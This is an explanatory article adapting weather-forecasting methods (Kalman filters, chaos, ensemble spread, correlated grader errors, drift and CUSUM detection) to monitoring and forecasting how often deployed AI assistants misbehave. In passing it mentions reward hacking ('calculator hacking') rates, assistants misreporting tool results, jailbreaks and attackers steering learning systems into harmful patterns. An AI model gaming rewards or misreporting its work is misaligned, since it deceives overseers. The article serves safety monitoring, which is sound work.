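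An operator could draw that curve by storing each forecast for one, two, four and eight weeks ahead and scoring it when the measurements arrive. Noise in those measurements would make the horizon look too short. Suppose deviations keep 90 percent of their size each week and the weekly changes are as large as in the worked update. The long-run variance of the rate is then 0.25 on the log scale, and measurement error adds 0.083. Even a perfect forecast would score only 0.75, and the score would fall to 0.5 after 1.9 weeks instead of 3.3. The operator can correct for this by subtracting the measurement variance from both squared errors before dividing, but this again requires knowing that variance.

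### Why weather forecasts have a limit

In the examples so far, old information loses value because new random changes accumulate. Weather forecasts also fail because errors in the starting conditions grow on their own.

Edward Lorenz described this sensitivity in the 1960s. In a *chaotic* system, two almost identical states move apart exponentially, even if the laws of motion contain no randomness. If errors double in a fixed time, the horizon is:

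```
horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)
```

Halving the initial error therefore extends the horizon by one doubling time. For example, if errors in a misbehaviour rate doubled every week on the log scale, the filter's usual uncertainty, a factor of 1.23, would grow to a factor of 2 in about 1.7 weeks. Halving the initial error would add a week, whereas in the random walk even eliminating it added less than a week.

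Under the formula, better observations always extend the horizon, but Lorenz's second argument, from 1969, sets an absolute limit. The atmosphere has structures of many sizes, and errors in small ones grow much faster, then spread to larger ones. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives error doubling times of about five days for large-scale circulation, based on early computer models, and a few minutes for structures the size of a thunderstorm.

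Suppose errors take 5 days to spread from large storms to the whole weather map, and half as long for each step down in size. Observing successively finer levels of detail extends the forecast by 5 days, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The total never reaches 10 days, however fine the observations become. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect.

*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) gives early estimates of the limit of weather prediction as 7, 10 and about 14 days. Zhang, Sun and colleagues revisited the question with modern global models in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), partly by running the same model from nearly identical starts and watching the runs separate. They found a limit of about two weeks, according to Penn State, where Zhang worked. Forecasts were then reliable for nine or ten days, and gaining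 the extra days would require a nearly perfect model and initial errors about a tenth as large. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster is predicting. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites experiments in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging over an ensemble extended skill to about 23 days.

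Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts matched what the atmosphere had actually done. Forecasts from the adjusted conditions were useful for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill at 33 days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the adjustment uses later weather. Part of the gain also came from compensating for flaws in GraphCast. The same starting conditions reduced the four-day error by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, another learned model, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim still take the result as a sign that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz's argument implies.

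Learned weather models lack the butterfly effect, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. This explanation matters for anyone forecasting an average. The team tested it on a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time steps, learned their typical evolution but not the rapid error growth. Its errors grew about eight times more slowly than those of a network trained on the full data, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate.

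A weekly misbehaviour rate is similarly coarse, since it reflects only whether the behaviour occurred in each conversation. By analogy, an operator might forecast the rate better from past rates than from a detailed simulation of every user. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail is part of the reason that learned models struggle with unprecedented extremes, which also worry operators.

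### Systems that learn after release

Errors can grow on their own only if the system's present behaviour affects its later behaviour. A model with fixed weights and no memory starts every conversation afresh, so nothing carries over inside the system itself, though its users still remember and adapt. Many current products do carry something over. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of learning after release:

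- At the first level, the system adapts within one conversation, because each reply depends on the earlier turns. The adaptation disappears when the conversation ends.
- At the second, it writes to a store that lasts between conversations, such as a chatbot's memory or an agent's files.
- At the third, experience changes the system's own parameters, such as its weights. This is mostly still research.

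They argue that a test at release describes only the starting point of such a system, and that evaluators should also map which behaviours it can reach and forecast where a particular copy is heading. They propose running copies through long simulated histories, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy, and training a monitor on the results. The monitor would predict a system's later behaviour, with a stated uncertainty, from its current state and expected inputs. This is close to the forecasting half of data assimilation, with one copy of an assistant as the system being forecast.

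Chaos is the first of two possible obstacles that Pacchiardi and colleagues see. If two copies of a system with almost the same memory and inputs diverge exponentially, a monitor trained on simulated histories will fail on real ones beyond some horizon. They call this plausible because the operations that update a system's context, memory or weights are highly nonlinear, but they don't report measuring it. One diverging pair of histories is enough to demonstrate chaos, while ruling it out would require a guarantee about every state the system could enter.

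The second obstacle is that the system may have several *attractors*, which are patterns of behaviour that it tends to settle into and stay in. Stored notes can reinforce a pattern by influencing what the assistant retrieves and writes next, and users can reinforce one by rewarding it. Every simulated history might end in a harmless pattern even though a rare sequence of inputs would lead to a harmful one, and an attacker could search for that sequence. The two obstacles are independent, because a system can have several attractors without being chaotic.

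They suggest designing systems to avoid both problems. One option is a *contractive* update rule, meaning that differences between two copies shrink over time. The example in which deviations keep 90 percent of their size is contractive, which is why its forecasts settle to the mean. A developer could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the horizon over which predictions hold, or pause and reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer track it.

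Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that chaos and multiple attractors may be unavoidable in any general-purpose learning system, but they argue that only experiments of the kind they propose could settle the question. They also argue that output filters are not enough, because a system may develop abilities or tendencies that the filters miss or catch too late. Researchers can already test a learning system by repeating all the tests after each learning step. That works for a system learning a few defined tasks, but not for a general assistant that learns separately from each of its users.

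The objections do not establish how large the effects are. Pacchiardi and colleagues' examples of behaviour spreading in unintended ways come mostly from deliberate training. In one, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often. Chaos over weeks of deployment remains a hypothesis until someone runs the long simulated histories.

### Small changes in a single conversation

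In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) directly measured sensitivity within a single response. They gave a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) the same prompt many times, with tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. They removed all randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next token, so any difference in the text had to come from the changes.

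In about 90 percent of pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference between the model's internal states sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the model was continuing two different texts, and they quickly diverged. Errors in the atmosphere grow smoothly from the start, but here the difference did not appear in the text until it was large enough to change which of two tokens the model chose.

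The team also limited how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never separated. With a very short window, they separated almost at once. With a medium window, they never separated, because the altered prompt left the window while the texts were still identical. With a long window, they separated after a delay. Forgetting therefore prevented divergence in some cases, much as a contractive memory would.

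Chaos researchers usually report a *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which small differences grow. Jaca and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact values here, because differences that grow in sudden jumps fit an exponential curve poorly. Their results on diverging text also come from only one model and cover differences in wording and meaning, not in behaviour. Two chains of reasoning can use different words and still reach the same answer, or both be honest.

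An earlier paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025), called language models chaotic based on a similar exponent. That exponent describes how signals change from one layer of the network to the next while the model processes its input, so it is irrelevant to changes over weeks.

There is also some evidence of attractors. Language models sometimes repeat the same words indefinitely, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats such a loop as a well that the model can escape through random sampling. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models, the chance of escape varied with the randomness of the sampling as physics predicts for a particle in a well. Each repetition also deepened the well, up to a point, because it added the repeated text to the context.

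Farid's survey sorts about 200 papers by three kinds of time: network layers, training steps and response tokens. It has no category for weeks of deployment. Even for tokens, Farid warns that the mathematics transfers only partly, because the context keeps growing and the system never returns to an earlier state.

### Why the average can still be predictable

An operator usually samples tokens at random, so two users with the same prompt get different replies even if the system isn't chaotic. Predicting which conversation will go wrong may be nearly impossible. If 64 in 100,000 conversations go wrong, a forecast that every conversation will be fine is right 99.94 percent of the time, but it identifies none of the failures. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, separates accuracy from skill because forecasts like this one are accurate but not skilful.

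The rate at which conversations go wrong is much easier to predict than whether a particular one will. If conversations go wrong independently of each other, 100,000 of them will contain 64 cases, give or take 8. Ten million will contain 6,400, give or take 80, an error of just over 1 percent. Each conversation remains as unpredictable as before, but the random variation averages out over many of them.

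Climate relates to weather in a similar way. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Helsinki on a given day next July, but decades of records show how often it rains there in July. That frequency depends on slow influences such as sunlight and the position of the oceans, and an error in today's starting conditions has no lasting effect on it. For an assistant, the slow influences are the model, its system prompt and tools, and what people use it for. While those stay the same, chaos within conversations doesn't limit how far ahead an operator can forecast the rate.

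Averaging over many conversations removes only the random variation that is independent between them. If a popular new jailbreak or a changed tool multiplies the chance in every conversation by 1.25, the overall rate rises by the same factor whether the service handles a thousand conversations or a billion. The drift term Q in the Kalman filter represents these shared changes, and they determine how long a prediction of the rate stays useful.

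Memory complicates this. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that random influences can make a system's long-run statistics independent of where it started, but that this does not establish how the system behaves over a limited period. Suppose an assistant's memory occasionally settles into a pattern in which it misbehaves 50 times as often, and that this happens to another 0.1 percent of users each week. The overall rate of misbehaviour then rises by about 5 percent of its original value every week, and after ten weeks it is about 50 percent higher. A test on new accounts would miss the rise. An operator who tracked the share of affected users could forecast it well, even without knowing which users would be affected next.

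This reasoning only works with many separate histories to average over. Memories kept for each user provide them, but a system that updates one shared model from everyone's conversations has only one history. If that history were chaotic, even the rate would be hard to forecast, and counting more conversations wouldn't help. The operator could still collect the updates, test them together and release them on fixed dates, so that the shared model stays the same between releases.

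## When disagreement in an ensemble signals uncertainty

An operator has to know how fast a forecast's error grows to know how long the forecast stays useful. Weather services judge this growth from the spread of an ensemble. This works only if the spread matches the real error, which is the fourth of the six conditions.

In weather forecasting, disagreement within an ensemble is a fairly good sign of uncertainty. For AI systems, disagreement between models or forecasts is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they often make the same mistakes.

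### The spread-error ratio

The usual test compares the spread with the error of the ensemble's mean, averaged over many forecasts. For an ensemble of n members:

```
ratio = √[ (n + 1)/n × (average variance of the members)
                     / (average squared error of their mean) ]
```

A ratio of 1 means the spread is the right size on average. Below 1, the members are closer together than the errors justify, and above 1, they are too far apart.

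The target is 1 on the assumption that reality behaves like one more member of the ensemble, so that someone who saw the n + 1 values without labels could never learn to pick out the real one. Reality and each member vary around the centre of the distribution with variance V, and the mean of the n members varies around it with variance V/n. The expected squared distance between reality and the ensemble mean is therefore V + V/n, or (n + 1)/n times the members' variance. Without correcting for that factor, a perfect ensemble of 50 would score 0.99, but one of two would score only 0.82.

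*Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) splits this interchangeability into three conditions. Reality and the members must have the same long-run mean and variance, and the members must correlate with reality as strongly as they do with each other.

As with skill, an operator has to subtract the measurement variance from the squared error first. In the worked example from the Kalman filter, the forecast variance settles at about 0.094 and the measurement variance is 0.083. An operator who skipped the subtraction would calculate a ratio of 0.73 for a perfect ensemble and widen it unnecessarily. The test is also slow, because even after a year of weekly forecasts, chance alone moves the ratio by about 10 percent either way.

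### How weather ensembles score

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, built a 49-member ensemble from Aardvark Weather, a neural network that forecasts directly from raw observations. The ensemble's ratio of spread to error was 0.60 at the starting time, which is far too narrow. It was 1.03 one day ahead and 0.93 ten days ahead, and stayed nearly right between them. ECMWF's operational ensemble was too wide one day ahead, at 1.24, and then settled just above 1.

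ECMWF's forecasts were still much better. The Aardvark ensemble did 71 percent worse one day ahead on a standard score for probability forecasts. The ratio can be good even when the errors are large, because it only measures whether the error range fits them.

A learned ensemble's ratio can also cross 1 as it forecasts further ahead. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) report ratios close to 1 for a 50-member ensemble. The ensemble was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours, then too narrow, then about right.

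The ratio tests only the average variance, so an ensemble can pass it and still give poor probabilities. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the weather fell inside the 90 percent intervals of three leading systems, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. The intervals mostly contained the weather less than 90 percent of the time, and they did worst on unusually hot or wet days.

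Their remedy adjusts the width of the interval after each forecast. A miss widens the next interval by 0.9 of a fixed step, and a hit narrows it by 0.1 of a step, so the adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses. In their tests, the share of hits came within one percentage point of the 90 percent target within days. An operator who forecasts one rate a week would have much less data to adjust with, since a correct 90 percent interval should miss only about five times a year. The method also guarantees the right share of hits only over all forecasts together, not for extremes.

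### When a narrow ensemble should become narrower

Dirkson and Buehner show that when the ratio is below 1, increasing the spread, for example by inflation, can be a change in the wrong direction. In one of their cases, reality has a long-run variance of 1 and the members have a variance of 4, so the members swing twice as far from the long-run mean. Each member has a correlation of 0.9 with reality and with the other members. The equivalent for an operator would be a simulator that reliably detects changes in behaviour but exaggerates all of them.

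The table follows from their formulas, for 50 members.

| Ensemble | Average variance | Squared error of the mean | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Random noise added to each member | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Each member moved halfway to the long-run mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The original ensemble mean is no more useful than always forecasting the long-run mean, which would give a squared error of 1. Adding noise makes the ratio between spread and error perfect but doesn't improve the forecast. Halving the swings also makes the ratio perfect, and it removes 90 percent of the squared error. This halves the spread, even though the spread looked too small at the start.

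Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble over two summer months. In part of the southeastern United States, the ensemble's spread looked essentially perfect after they removed the average bias. Yet the members varied more than the real temperatures did, and the ensemble forecast very warm days too often.

They recommend checking the three conditions for interchangeability one at a time. Operators will find it hard to check the long-run variance, because estimating it takes a long record and few models stay in service unchanged long enough to provide one.

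### A spread that never changes

Even an ensemble with the right average spread may not show which forecasts to distrust. Suppose an operator's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.2 in nine weeks out of ten, and by a factor of 2.7 in the tenth, when something unusual happens. Averaged on the log scale, the typical error is a factor of about 1.45. An ensemble with a spread of 1.45 every week has a spread-to-error ratio of 1, but it is too wide in the ordinary weeks and much too narrow in the unusual ones. Because its spread never changes, it doesn't help the operator tell the two kinds of week apart.

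An operator can test for this by sorting the forecasts by spread and computing the ratio separately for the narrow and wide ones. If the spread carries information, the wide forecasts have larger errors and both groups have ratios near 1. The ensemble in this example would give the operator nothing to sort. A better ensemble could be sorted, but with about five unusual weeks a year, chance would move the ratio for those weeks by about 30 percent.

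### Three ensembles that measure different things

People who work with language models use "ensemble" for at least three arrangements, and only one corresponds to a weather ensemble.

If an operator samples 10 replies to the same prompt from one model and the assistant misbehaves in 3 of them, its chance of misbehaving on that prompt is probably around 30 percent. This variation between replies is part of the behaviour the operator wants to forecast. It doesn't measure how wrong next week's forecast will be.

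An operator can also ask several models to judge the same item, such as whether a reply contains a fabricated fact. Their disagreement is evidence about measurement error, which the Kalman filter represents with R.

A forecast ensemble consists of rival predictions of the same future rate, and its spread is an estimate of P, the variance of the forecast's error. This is the arrangement that matches the weather case. Its members could differ in four ways:

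- **Traffic mix.** Members could replay conversations from different weeks, or assume that coding tasks make up a larger share.
- **Grader.** Members could use different graders, or different plausible values for one grader's error rates.
- **Simulator.** Members could use different serving software or different simulated tools.
- **Trend model.** One member could assume no change, another a gradual return to the long-run mean, and another a fitted trend.

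The spread-error ratio can't reveal a grader bias that the forecasts and the measurements share.

Nobody seems to have published a spread-error ratio for an ensemble like this. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 allow a crude version with two members, persistence and simulation. Across the 20 categories, the variance between the two averages 0.245 on the log scale, and the squared error of their mean averages 0.54. With the correction for two members, the ratio is 0.82. The spread is a little narrow, but 20 categories from one release are too few to distinguish the ratio from 1.

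The two calculator-hacking forecasts, 11.0 and 1.7 per 100,000, show how disagreement in such an ensemble could warn of a large error. They are far enough apart to imply a typical error of about a factor of 5 around their geometric midpoint of 4.3. The measured rate of 35.2 was about 8 times the midpoint, which is a large error but not a very surprising one given that spread. An operator who had only the simulation would have had no such warning.

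### How shared errors escape the spread

The spread contains only the part of the error on which the members differ, and averaging can reduce only that part. If n estimates have errors of equal size and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent errors. They are therefore worth

```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

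independent estimates. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 9 / 4.52, or about two. However many judges the operator adds, the number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 2.3 in this case.

For forecasts, the same assumptions also give the spread-error ratio:

```
ratio = √[ (n + 1)(1 − r) / (1 + (n − 1) × r) ]
```

| Correlation of the members' errors | Ratio with 10 members | Ratio with 100 members |
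| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In a perfect forecast ensemble, the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, because every member misses whatever was unforeseeable about the week being forecast, and this accounts for half of each member's squared error. Averaging the members therefore never reduces squared error more than averaging two members with independent errors would, and the ensemble's main benefit is the error range it provides. When judges label items that have a settled answer, nothing is unforeseeable, so the ideal correlation between their errors is zero.

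For persistence and simulation, whose errors had a correlation of 0.63, the formula gives the ratio of about 0.82 found above. Errors from repeated runs of one faulty simulator would have a correlation close to 1, and the last column shows that adding runs wouldn't help in that case.

### Evidence that models fail together

Most of the evidence on correlated errors comes from models that answer or judge the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On a task that involved choosing the better of two replies, they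 were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine agreed on 319 items, and 90.9 percent of those verdicts were right. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time when they all agreed.

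The panel's vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8 percent. On the other two sentence datasets, the best judge beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. But the average judge was right on only 67.5 percent of items, so an operator who didn't know which judge was best would still have gained from using the panel.

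Some of the shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If nine models all choose the minority reading of an ambiguous sentence, all nine are counted as wrong.

On questions with firmer answers, models also fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2 percent of the problems. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.1 to 2.3 percent.

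An average correlation can't determine how often everyone fails, as a small example shows. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, exactly as if their errors were independent. That is compatible with two very different situations:

- On a quarter of the questions nobody is wrong, and on each of the others exactly two models are wrong. All three never fail together.
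- On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on each of the others exactly one is wrong.

Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, so an operator who has measured only pairs of graders doesn't know how often the whole panel misses something.

Chen's gap is based on only 17 problems, and its size depends on how correlation is measured. An earlier version of the analysis used a cruder measure and put the gap at about 30-fold, but the corrected figure is about 2.5-fold. A faulty question or answer key would also make every model appear to fail at once.

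In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. All the models missed the same five. At least two of these misses reflect flaws in the test more than in the models, because one question was ambiguous and another depended on a document that the models never received.

Even so, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of that agreement is inevitable with only three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with about 75 percent for the average model and 90.5 percent for the best. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent. The vote probably fell short of the best model in part because it gave the weakest models equal weight.

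### Does choosing different model families help?

A natural remedy is to pick judges from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept it is

```
false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
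```

The rate of false agreement between two models is the overlap expected from independent errors plus a term that depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose both models have an error rate of 20 percent. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

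Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models and five datasets, mostly using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. An operator who replaces a good grader with a worse one from another developer could easily end up with more shared errors.

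They also detected some shared errors without human labels by giving both models a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims both models accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 2 to 11 percent were. These rates come from a test in which half of all claims are false, so they don't carry over to live traffic.

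An operator could apply the check to graders by asking them whether a reply reported a tool's result accurately and, separately, whether it misreported the result. But two graders that consistently make the same mistake would pass.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can help identify wrong answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable the words in one model's answer were according to a second model. They scored this signal by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. On a broad multiple-choice test, the signal scored 0.73 on average, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The method needs no labels and little computation.

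The results on trivia questions were mixed. For one pair of models, the second model's surprise scored 0.69 and the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.80. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Consulting a second model helps most when the first repeats the same wrong answer, because sampling the first model again won't reveal the error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, on ten tasks. Among the answers that a model repeated most consistently, the wrong ones differed much more from the other models' answers than the right ones did. Adding this disagreement to the model's own variation separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own variation alone. However, another language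 model decided which answers were right, so the study would not have counted mistakes that it shared with all five.

The second model has to differ substantially from the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and Allan Kevin T, 2026) compared a small model with a copy compressed by rounding its weights more coarsely. On the same scale as above, the disagreement between the two scored 0.684, while the model's own uncertainty, which takes no extra computation, scored 0.682. Asking the same model again with the answer options in a different order scored higher, at 0.732. For a forecast ensemble, this suggests that an operator gains more from changing the question or the method than from running slightly altered copies of one simulator.

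Operators may also be able to predict which models will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how well a compression program shortened two models' texts together and separately. Texts that compress well together share structure, even if they differ in length and vocabulary. Across 38 models, pairs that shared less structure in ordinary chat replies shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was modest but held on every test.

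Five-model ensembles chosen by this measure gave wrong majority votes about 10% less often than equally capable ensembles. Choosing models whose replies differed in meaning brought no such benefit once structure was accounted for. An operator could apply the measure to candidate graders before labelling anything.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence

These findings are consistent because the same correlation affects agreement and disagreement differently. Suppose two graders give yes-or-no labels and each is wrong 20 percent of the time.

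| | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both graders are wrong | 4% | 10% |
| The graders disagree | 32% | 20% |
| A label is wrong, if they agree | 6% | 12% |
| A given grader is wrong, if they disagree | 50% | 50% |
| Share of one grader's errors that disagreement exposes | 80% | 51% |

When the graders disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, whatever the correlation. Disagreement therefore raises the chance that a given grader is wrong from 20 percent to 50 percent in both columns. Correlation makes disagreements rarer and leaves more errors among the labels on which the graders agree. Gorbett and colleagues found that disagreement revealed only about 40 percent of the better probe's errors, an even smaller share than in the second column.

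Shared errors do more damage when the behaviour is rare. The earlier grader flags 51 real cases and 50 clean conversations in every 100,000. If a second grader has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both graders flag about 41 of the same real cases and almost none of the same clean conversations. If the second grader instead repeats half of the first one's false flags, both flag 25 clean conversations along with the 41 real cases, and 38 percent of the joint flags are wrong. An operator who treated a double flag as confirmation would overstate the number of real cases among the double-flagged conversations by about 60 percent.

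Operators should treat the spread of a forecast ensemble as a minimum estimate of its error. When the forecasts differ widely, most of them must be wrong, so the operator should widen the error range and grade more conversations. When they agree, their past errors are a better guide to the likely error than their spread.

The GPT-5.4 figures suggest how to combine the two. The spread between persistence and simulation accounts for about 0.37 of the squared error of 0.54 on the log scale, leaving 0.17 that the spread does not account for. An operator could add this 0.17 to the variance of every later forecast, so that even two identical predictions would have an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. The figure comes from a single release, so the operator should re-estimate it after each new one.

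## How to notice that the system itself has changed

A provider can change how an AI model behaves without realising it. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16 percent of requests to one model at their peak. Three times that year, rogue employees or faulty updates exposed users of the chatbot Grok on X to altered system prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases.

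The fifth of the six conditions is that the system changes gradually or that someone notices when it changes suddenly. AI systems often change suddenly. An operator can mostly meet this condition by logging its own releases, and an outsider can detect many changes to a model for a few dollars a year. But detecting a change doesn't show whether the model now behaves worse.

### Inputs, standards and models

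Medical regulators already distinguish several kinds of change, or *drift*. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. They define three kinds:

- **Covariate drift** is a change in the inputs. In one hospital study, a software update to a mammography scanner altered its images, and an unchanged AI system recalled three times as many women for further tests.
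- **Target drift** is a change in how common the outcome is, such as pneumonia during a pandemic.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If doctors adopt new criteria for a disease, the same patient may now count as ill.

A chat assistant's inputs change when users bring it different tasks. The correct outputs change when the facts change or the operator rewrites its rules. The model, its system prompt, and the software that runs it can also change.

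An operator can't tell from the overall misbehaviour rate whether the mix of conversations or the model has changed. Suppose 20 percent of conversations involve tools, and these go wrong 200 times in 100,000, while the rest go wrong 30 times in 100,000. The overall rate is 64 in 100,000. If the share of tool conversations doubles, the overall rate rises to 98. It also rises to 98 if an update instead raises the rate in tool conversations from 200 to 370. The operator can keep the rate for each type of conversation and reweight them if only the mix changed, but has to measure them again if the model changed.

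Two tests would help separate the causes. Regrading old replies can reveal a change in the grader or the rules, and rerunning a fixed set of prompts can reveal a change in the model or its surroundings. If neither result changes, the most likely explanation is a change in what users ask. Several causes can also act together, and Rotalinti and colleagues say it remains an open problem to work out how much each contributes to a decline in performance.

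### What a smooth filter does after a jump

Suppose the true misbehaviour rate jumps from 40 to 200 per 100,000 and every later measurement happens to be exactly right. The table shows the estimates from two Kalman filters that use the measurement error from the worked update. One is set for the rate to drift by a factor of 1.25 a week, as before, and the other for a factor of 1.05.

| Weeks of data since the jump | Filter expecting 1.25 | Filter expecting 1.05 |
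| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 94 | 51 |
| 2 | 140 | 63 |
| 4 | 185 | 88 |
| 8 | 199 | 132 |
| Stated uncertainty throughout | factor of 1.23 | factor of 1.12 |

The stated uncertainty never changes because the variance formulas use P, Q and R but not the observations. A filter therefore gives the same error range whether the week's data fit its forecast or contradict it. After four weeks, the slower filter's estimate is 88, give or take 12 percent, when the true rate is more than twice as high.

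### Helping the filter catch up

If the operator knows the release date, the simplest remedy is to increase Q for that week. A reasonable value is about 0.58, the mean squared error of the persistence forecasts for GPT-5.4. The filter set for 1.25 then has a gain of 0.88 and reaches 166 after one week instead of 94. Its uncertainty also widens to a factor of 1.31. If the release changed nothing, the main drawback is a slightly wider range for a few weeks.

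An operator who doesn't know when the system changed can look for the date in the innovations. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) divides each squared innovation by its expected variance. These ratios should average 1. In the example, the ratio is 14.6 in the first week after the jump, so an operator would notice this jump at once.

A more drastic remedy is to discard the old estimate and restart from a broad prior. *An Adaptive Real-Time Forecasting Framework for Cryogenic Fluid Management in Space Systems* (2025) does this for fuel tanks. When the forecast error passes a safety threshold, the system stops forecasting, treats all earlier sensor data as obsolete and collects new data. For a chat assistant, this usually throws away too much information. The old rate is often a fair guide to the new one, as it was for GPT-5.4. For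 a rare behaviour with two or three cases a week, it may be the best information the operator has.

The operator can also run competing filters, each assuming the system changed on a different date. *A switching Kalman filter approach to online mitigation and correction* (2024) describes a filter for navigation sensors that may become corrupted. The filter keeps several branches, each with its own mean, covariance and likelihood, and updates all three with every new observation.

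In the example, one branch assumes no change and the other uses the wider Q. A measurement of 200 is about 120 times as likely under the second branch. If the operator had put the chance of a change in any given week at 1 in 50, the probability that one has happened is now about 71 percent. Weighting the branches by their probabilities gives an estimate of 141, uncertain by a factor of 1.44. This range is wider than either branch's own because the branches disagree, so here surprising data do increase the stated uncertainty. A full version adds a branch every week, and the operator has to drop the least likely ones to keep the number manageable.

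### Cumulative-sum charts

A fivefold jump is obvious, but a 1.5-fold rise is only 1.4 times the standard deviation of one week's measurement error. Factories have long used *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) charts to detect small lasting shifts like this. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend them for AI in hospitals. An operator could run one as follows:

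1. Record the current rate as a fixed reference.
2. Each week, divide the log of (measurement / reference) by the measurement's standard deviation, which is 0.29 in the example.
3. Subtract half the shift worth detecting, here 0.7, and add the result to a running total.
4. If the total is negative, set it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, here 3.

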